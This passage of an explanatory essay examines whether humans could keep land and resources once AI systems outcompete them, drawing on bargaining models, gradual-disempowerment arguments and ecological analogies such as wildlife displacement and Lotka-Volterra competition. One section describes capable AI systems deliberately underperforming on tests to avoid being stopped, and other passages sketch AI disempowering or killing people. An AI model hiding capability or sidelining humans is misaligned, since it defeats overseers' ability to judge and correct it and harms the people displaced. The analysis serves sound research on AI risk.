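The third reply is that laws can bind an AI whatever its goals are. Mohseni answers that somebody has to enforce the laws. If humans do, they must still be able to penalize the AI heavily. If another AI does, what matters is that AI's attitude to humans. An AI could also have a built-in constraint that makes it obey the law, but he counts that as a form of alignment.

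Hanson could object that AI systems might enforce the law to protect their own property, even if they cared nothing for humans. Most of Mohseni's results leave out this motive because they treat all AI systems as one party, so no system has to fear that its property will be taken next. Whether Hanson or Mohseni is right depends largely on how independent the AI systems are of one another. Rivals with different owners and goals would need courts, but copies of one model might settle their differences privately. Property law would then protect mainly humans, so AI systems could abandon it more easily.

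### Whether the rich would spare a little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes the hope that superintelligent AI systems would leave the Earth alone because it is such a small part of what they could have. His 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* compares asking them for the Earth's share of the Sun's light, about 4.5 ten-billionths, with asking Bernard Arnault, whose fortune was about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but most people who asked him would get nothing, because being able to afford a gift is not a reason to give it.

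One answer is that leaving humans their share is more like not stealing than like giving a gift. Arnault does not send strangers $77, but he doesn't break into their homes to take $77 either, since it would not be worth the trouble. If theft is the fair comparison, humans need only make taking their share slightly more trouble than it is worth. In Mohseni's model, an independent AI leaves humans a share if they could do more damage than the share is worth, which here means damage worth more than 4.5 ten-billionths of the AI's output. A civilisation that could collect all the Sun's light might be able to prevent even that much damage. It might also not need to attack the Earth, because if it surrounded the Sun with solar panels, the Earth would go dark unless it deliberately left a gap.

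Another answer is that AI systems would need to care about humans only slightly. If humans need only 4.5 ten-billionths of all resources, the minimum weight that AI systems must give to humans is less than one in a million at a capability of 1,000. AI systems trained on human writing and human feedback might well care about people that much. But if their goals are insatiable, the minimum weight keeps rising with capability and reaches 0.42 at a capability of a billion. AI systems that cared slightly about humans might also act on that concern in ways humans would hate, such as keeping a few of them in a zoo.

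Yudkowsky's argument is stronger against the hope that AI systems would be generous than against ownership backed by law. It also concerns a time when machines have already collected most of the sunlight that misses Earth, well after competition for farmland would begin.

### Agreements made in advance

Humans can bargain best while AI systems still need them, so they could try to agree on terms early. But an AI whose power is growing can't easily make a credible promise to keep those terms once it is stronger. Political scientists use the same problem to explain why a declining country may start a war with a rising one before the rival grows too strong.

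In Mohseni's version, humans can stop AI development after a first period of cooperation. They stop it if they expect a bad deal later, even when some later deal would benefit both sides. In one example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100. If the AI doesn't care about humans, humans stop mutually profitable development in 65 per cent of the future situations he considers. If the AI puts a weight of 0.8 on human interests, the share rises to 86 per cent, because a moderately caring AI gives humans a better deal at first and so leaves them with more to lose. The share falls to 43 per cent at a weight of 0.99 and to zero at 0.998 or higher.

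A policy of stopping any highly capable AI also gives such an AI a reason to do badly on tests, even a well-meaning one if it wants to continue. If hiding capability is easy and unlikely to be detected, all capable systems do it, and humans can no longer use the tests to decide when to stop. Mohseni therefore recommends against basing the decision on capability alone. He suggests also tracking how much AI systems still depend on people for labour, chips and power, and building ways for AI systems to commit to future terms while humans can still refuse to go on.

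### States that no longer need their citizens

Governments are supposed to enforce whatever terms humans secure, but automation could change whom governments serve. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states have treated people fairly well partly because they depended on people to function. Voting and consumer choice give people some direct control, but states have also needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to educate the population and grant it rights. If AI systems do the work, earn the taxable profits and staff the army, that reason weakens even if every AI system obeys orders.

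Kulveit and colleagues offer "rentier states" as a partial precedent. A government funded by oil revenue depends less on taxpayers, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and a wealthy elite. But it still needs human soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. An automated security force would not refuse unless it was designed to, and it might detect protests before they began.

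The argument seriously challenges plans to support people with taxes on AI. Politicians need the cooperation of citizens whose taxes fund the state. If the state instead pays citizens out of AI profits, it gains power over them, since it could reduce the payments of anyone who caused trouble. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. People can no longer rely on the economy for support, so they depend entirely on the state, which is under similar pressure to neglect them. They also doubt that making each AI system obey its user would be enough. A company that kept human managers on principle could lose its market to one that did not, and a country that kept a human army might fear its neighbours.

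*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises such theories as vague. Another difficulty is that states already support many people who provide neither work nor much tax. Pensioners do well in most rich democracies because they vote, and they will go on voting after automation. But they also paid taxes for decades and have working relatives, so their treatment doesn't show how a state would behave if nobody worked.

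The evidence from oil states is mixed too. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to produce dictatorship. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. Many oil-rich dictatorships had weak institutions before they had oil.

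Democracies have an advantage if the order of events matters, because they could establish a legal right to a share of AI profits before people lose their economic importance. A constitutional right would be harder to withdraw than a yearly payment that politicians vote on. The safest time to test that right in court would be while judges, tax officials and soldiers are still human and can refuse to serve a government that ignores the ruling.

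## What human dominance over other species shows

Other animals have never had courts, votes or title deeds, and humans have taken over much of what those animals once lived on. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell asks whether machines might do the same to people, which he calls the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage about ten million years ago, and gorillas' survival now depends on what humans do. Russell worries that people could end up in the same position if they built machines much more intelligent than themselves.

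The comparison supports the competition scenario only to the extent that other animals declined because humans used the same resources. Humans also killed many animals directly, and hunting can wipe out a species that still has plenty to eat.

### How much humans have displaced

Ecologists often compare species by biomass, the total weight of all their members. According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), livestock and pets make up 59 per cent of the world's mammal biomass, humans 36 per cent and wild mammals 5 per cent. Dogs, including strays, weigh about as much as all the wild mammals on land. The article's figures give this history, in millions of tonnes:

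| Period | Wild land mammals | Humans and domesticated mammals |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | 120 | Almost none |
| 10,000 years ago | 90 | Almost none |
| 1850 | 50 | 200 |
| Today | About 20 | About 1,050 |

Whales and other marine mammals have declined too. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that all wild mammals, on land and at sea, weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s. The Weizmann Institute, whose researchers led the study, puts their present weight at 60 million tonnes.

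Humans took over food that other species had used, but they also added energy through fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser and more productive crops, and mammals as a whole now weigh about nine times as much as they did 100,000 years ago. By 1850, about 0.35 tonnes of wild land mammals had disappeared for every tonne of people and livestock then alive. Today the figure is about 0.1 tonnes, but people and livestock weigh five times as much as in 1850, so wild mammals have continued to decline. A machine economy could likewise use land more and more efficiently and still leave humans with less of it.

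The older figures are very uncertain. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that news media and campaigners have largely ignored this uncertainty, and that herbivores may once have been more abundant than the usual estimates suggest. Researchers also disagree about present-day figures. The estimate for wild land mammals relies on population reports for only about 6 per cent of species, and a rival method gives 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, call the higher estimate unreasonable and note that ten species make up about 85 per cent of it. Even 55 million tonnes would be only about 5 per cent of all mammal biomass.

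Another way to measure human dominance is by the share of plant growth that people take. Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025), in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*, estimate that humans appropriated 19 per cent of the plant growth that would have occurred in 2020 if nobody had used the land. This includes plants harvested or destroyed during harvest, plus growth lost to land use, such as when a pasture produces less than the forest it replaced. The share was 36 per cent in Europe and 14 per cent in North America. Cropland covers 12 per cent of the land but accounts for half of the growth appropriated. In Asia, fertiliser and irrigation have raised yields so much that farmers harvest more from cropland than wild plants would have grown there.

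Other estimates differ, partly because researchers define appropriation differently. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* cites an older estimate of about 33 per cent. In *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*, Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013) found that appropriation grew more slowly than the human population, which increased almost fourfold over the same period.

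Humans take about a fifth of plant growth on land, yet wild land mammals have lost more than four fifths of their biomass. Hunting is part of the reason. Also, much plant growth turns into wood or feeds insects, fungi and bacteria, and farmers want the fertile plains where large grazing animals used to live. Machines might similarly use a small share of the world's resources and still take most of what humans need, if they used the same places.

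### Hunting, lost habitat and lost food

Ritchie (2021) counts more than 178 large mammal species that died out in the Quaternary megafauna extinction, mostly between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. Mammoths and giant ground sloths were among them. Scientists have argued for decades over whether humans or the climate caused the extinction.

The main evidence that humans caused the extinction of many large animals is the timing. Large animals disappeared at different times on different continents, often after people arrived, and earlier ice ages had ended without comparable losses. In New Zealand, the giant flightless birds called moa died out within about two centuries of Polynesian settlement, while the climate changed little. Lemoine and colleagues (2023) found that extinctions around the world matched the spread of humans better than changes in climate.

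North America is harder to interpret because people spread across it as the last ice age was ending, and archaeologists have found few sites where people clearly killed the extinct species. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a rough measure of population size and found that declines in large animals correlated with temperature changes but not with human population growth. Both causes may have contributed, since hunting can wipe out a population that a changing climate has already reduced.

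Land mammals lost about 30 million tonnes of biomass between 100,000 and 10,000 years ago, and competition with humans for food can't explain much of this loss. The few million people alive at the end of that period weighed about 0.2 million tonnes in total, so they could not have eaten enough of the other animals' food to matter. But a small number of hunters can wipe out a species that breeds slowly.

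Whaling is a more recent example. Marine mammals have lost about 70 per cent of their biomass since the 1850s, according to Nature Asia, mainly because the larger species declined. Whalers wanted oil and meat and were not competing with whales for food. Only about 2 per cent of marine mammal species have died out, and numbers have recovered moderately in recent decades, after most countries stopped commercial whaling. AI systems would have no obvious use for human bodies, so the nearest equivalent to hunting would be a war, or machines treating people as pests.

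Habitat loss is much more like the competition scenario. A farmer who ploughs up a prairie doesn't want to kill the animals there, but they lose their food and shelter. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* reports that species are dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the natural rate and names habitat loss as a major contributor. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* notes that livestock farming alone occupies more than a quarter of the world's land.

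The two causes often work together. In the Caatinga, a dry forest region in Brazil, *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* (2025) added up the body weights of the medium and large mammal species at each of 73 sites. The average total has fallen from about 390 kilograms to 90. Large species suffered most, as expected from hunting, but they also need the most land.

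People turned prairies into farmland without having to buy the land from the bison. The bison lost it the way humans would lose theirs if AI systems ignored property rights altogether. We can learn little from the history of other species about whether ownership would protect humans, because no other species has ever legally owned its land.

### South American marsupials and Neanderthals

In the passage that Joy quotes, Hans Moravec bases his comparison with South America on competition: "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors." He attributes the northern mammals' success there to slightly more effective metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems. Palaeontological evidence now supports very little of this account.

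Most South American mammals, including sloths, armadillos, monkeys and many hoofed animals, were placentals like those in the north, not marsupials. The best case for Moravec is the sparassodonts, meat-eating relatives of marsupials, one of which had sabre teeth. But Prevosti, Forasiepi and Zimicz (2013) found that sparassodonts had been declining for millions of years and were gone before the big northern cats and dogs arrived. The northern carnivores that did overlap with them were relatives of raccoons, which probably ate mostly different food.

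Northern mammals did fare better overall. About half of South America's mammal genera (groups of closely related species) now descend from northern immigrants, and far fewer southern groups became established in the north. Carrillo and colleagues (2020) analysed about 20,000 fossil finds and traced the imbalance to higher extinction among native South American mammals. Competition could have caused those extinctions, but so could northern predators or a changing climate.

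The losses took far longer than a few thousand years. Most geologists date the completed land bridge between the Americas to about 3 million years ago. Toxodon, a native plant-eater the size of a rhinoceros, lived alongside the newcomers for most of that time and disappeared only about 12,000 years ago, after humans had arrived. Marsupials are still doing well. Latin America has more than 100 species of opossum, and one species has spread as far north as Canada.

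Neanderthals are a closer comparison, because they made tools, hunted the same animals as *Homo sapiens* and may have been able to speak. They died out about 40,000 years ago, after overlapping with *Homo sapiens* in Europe for several thousand years. In simulations by Axel Timmermann (2020), Neanderthals disappeared at a realistic time only if *Homo sapiens* was better at getting food. But Vaesen and colleagues (2019) found that inbreeding and bad luck could have eliminated such a small population without any competition. The two groups also had children together, and most people outside Africa still get about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals. Competition is a plausible cause of the Neanderthals' extinction, but the evidence doesn't show that it was decisive.

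### When one competitor excludes another

Competition can eliminate a species. In the 1930s, the biologist Georgii Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in the same tubes on the same food, and one of them always died out. Biologists call this competitive exclusion, the loss of one species because another uses the same limiting resource more effectively. When Gause paired one of the original two with a third species that fed mainly at the bottom of the tube, both survived.

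The standard model of this process is a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Applied to humans and machines, they are:

dH/dt = r × H × (1 − (H + aM) / K_H)

dM/dt = q × M × (1 − (M + bH) / K_M)

H and M are the numbers of humans and machines, and the left-hand sides are how fast those numbers change. K_H and K_M are capacities, the largest population of each that could be sustained without the other. The overlap, a, is how much each machine reduces the number of humans that can be sustained, and b is how much each human reduces the number of machines that can be sustained. The growth rates r and q affect how fast the populations change but not, in this example, their final sizes.

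Suppose there is room for 10 humans (each could stand for a billion people) or 100 machines, and humans have almost no effect on machines, so b is close to zero. The machines then grow to 100 whatever the humans do. The human population stops changing when:

H = K_H − a × K_M

If each machine removes 0.05 of a human place, 100 machines remove 5 places and 5 humans remain. If each removes 0.2, they would remove 20 places, which is more than exist, so humans die out. A larger machine population makes the same overlap more dangerous:

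| Human places each machine removes | Humans left if machine capacity is 100 | If it is 200 | If it is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.005 | 9.5 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Humans survive only if the overlap is less than K_H/K_M, the ratio of human capacity to machine capacity. With a human capacity of 10, that limit is 0.1 when machine capacity is 100 and 0.01 when it is 1,000. If the machine population grew tenfold, humans would be as well off as before only if each machine used a tenth as much of the resources humans depend on.

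AI systems could become numerous while displacing few humans if most of them expanded somewhere else. If 900 of the 1,000 machines run in deserts or in space and remove no places for humans, the other 100 still remove only 5. Gause's bottom-feeding species survived through the same kind of separation, which is also Korinek's condition that AI systems have no use for what humans live on.

Doubling farm yields would make room for 20 humans instead of 10, but each machine on farmland would also displace twice as many people. The human population would rise from 5 to 10 at the original overlap of 0.05, but at 0.2 machines would already occupy all the land, so higher yields would not save anyone.

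The equations leave out most of what might protect humans. Unlike red squirrels competing with grey squirrels, human landowners can charge machines rent. A government could also reduce the overlap by keeping data centres and solar plants off farmland. The model is therefore a reasonable guide to what happens if property and law fail, or if machines already own the land.

The overlap can also be negative, which means that one species makes room for another. Humans have had that effect on cattle.

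### The animals that did well

Cattle are the most successful mammals on Earth by biomass, making up 38 per cent of the mammal total, slightly more than humans do. But farmers decide which cattle breed, what they eat and when they die. A dairy cow can live for about 20 years, yet farmers usually slaughter her at around five. Being useful protects animals only while nothing else does their job better, and working horses lost that protection when machines replaced them. Under full automation, humans could not rely on being useful to protect them either.

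Pets don't have to produce anything, because their owners feed them for company. Many dogs get better medical care than some people do, but owners decide where their pets live and whether they have young. Joy quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, that describes a similar future for people. In it, a kindly human elite, rather than the machines it controls, meets everyone else's needs and gives them hobbies, and the masses end up with the status of domestic animals.

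Whether AI systems would keep people in comfort depends on how much it would cost them. Pet-keeping has survived because it costs most owners only a small part of their income. The competition that Hendrycks describes might lead AI systems to cut even small expenses of that kind.

Rats and crows survive without human goodwill because they live on what people drop, store badly or throw away. Deer and boars have also survived, and they make up almost half the biomass of wild land mammals, according to Our World in Data. Both can feed on crops at the edge of a forest. Humans would find it harder to live this way among machines, because cities throw away food, while data centres mostly give off heat, which has few uses beyond warming greenhouses. People also trap and poison rats, and the machines in Critch and Tsimerman's story kill protesters for the same reason.

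Protected animals survive because people value them. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, the number of mountain gorillas rose from about 250 in 1981 to about 600 in 2016, with the help of armed patrols, vets and tourists who now pay $1,500 each to visit them in Rwanda. Most other gorillas get much less protection, and their numbers are falling.

Legal protection without money often achieves little. *Underperformance of African Protected Area Networks* (2014) found that large mammals in Zambia's national parks had about 74 per cent less biomass than the land could support. The shortfall was 94 per cent in the country's game management areas, where protection is weaker. Across parks, management areas and large game ranches, places with private or charitable support had 1,592 kilograms of wild hoofed animals per square kilometre, against 233 elsewhere. Some of this difference may be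 because donors prefer places that still have plenty of animals. There was a similar difference between places where people lived, with 268 kilograms, and places where they did not, with 1,755.

| Position | Why the animals survive | What could end it | Could humans hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livestock | They produce something their keepers want | A cheaper substitute | Only while AI systems need human work |
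| Pets | Their keepers enjoy their company | Cost, or loss of interest | If AI systems care about people |
| Rats and crows | They live on surplus | Less waste, or pest control | Probably not for long |
| Protected wildlife | People value them and pay for protection | Lack of money or enforcement | If AI systems care about people and can afford to |

Humans would lack control in all four positions. A park ranger may care about gorillas, but the gorillas have no say in the park's boundaries. Humans could do better by remaining owners and lawmakers, roles no other animal has held.

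### What humans have that gorillas lack

People who doubt that AI systems would trade with humans sometimes point out that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, answers that ants could do plenty of useful work. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if the food were sugar. For $5 a day, such a colony could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. Ants could also clean the insides of pipes, which are much harder for people to reach.

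People can't get services from ants by force, since killing the ants would yield almost nothing. Grace thinks people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or promise to pay for it. AI systems can communicate with humans, so this obstacle would not prevent trade between them.

Grace concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to humans, since ants can do things that people can't. But even a creature with no special skills can be worth trading with if it is in the way. If ants would leave a kitchen in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain.

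The value of that trade depends on the alternative. A household might pay the ants up to $100 to leave if an exterminator costs $100, but very little if one costs $1, and the ants lose the kitchen either way. Similarly, a village that accepted money to make way for a solar plant would need somewhere else to live and grow food. Being able to talk would help humans most if they also had something AI systems wanted, or could make removing them expensive.

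Human history includes many encounters between groups that could talk and trade but had very unequal power. The United States made hundreds of treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them. Farrell and colleagues (2021) estimated that Indigenous peoples in what is now the United States had lost almost 99 per cent of their historical land. Epidemics had weakened these peoples, and settlers wanted the land more than trade. But some treaties proved valuable much later, when courts were willing to enforce them against the stronger party. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes in Washington State to up to half of the catchable salmon in their traditional fishing grounds.

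One reply to Russell is that humans became dominant through culture and cooperation more than individual intelligence. A lone person in a forest has no power over a gorilla, so a machine that was merely cleverer than any human would not automatically take over. But AI systems may be unusually good at cooperating. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge, and one system can pass what it learns to others much faster than people can teach each other.

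The other main difference is that gorillas had no influence over what humans would want, while people design AI systems, train them on human writing and, like dog breeders, choose which ones to keep. Russell thinks the gorilla problem can be solved through design. He proposes machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those are. Such a machine would have reason to ask before turning a wheat field into a solar plant, and to let people switch it off if they objected.

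Training on human culture is only partly reassuring, because human writing also records how people have treated other animals. A system that learned to treat weaker beings as people usually have would be dangerous to humans. People protect some forests and rivers because they need clean air and water. Machines would have less reason to look after the natural world, since they could run in air that people can't breathe.

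*Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) suggests keeping people on Earth safe by building all of corporate law, including human rights and limits on monopoly, into the motives of robot companies, so that they would have no desire to cheat. Built-in "police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against any that went rogue, and companies that grew too large would have to split up. Unlike the marsupials in Moravec's later comparison, humans would decide what their competitors wanted.

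Moravec expected this control to weaken in space. If a company on Earth failed, its divisions elsewhere in the solar system would no longer be constrained by human customers, taxes or voters. They would redesign themselves, and their built-in laws would gradually matter less. He thought many might stay decent, since a good reputation is valuable to anything long-lived, but he also expected those that fell behind to be "eaten" by their neighbours. He suggested that the police clauses might also cover defending the Earth. That would work only while the companies that still obeyed the clauses were stronger than those that had stopped.
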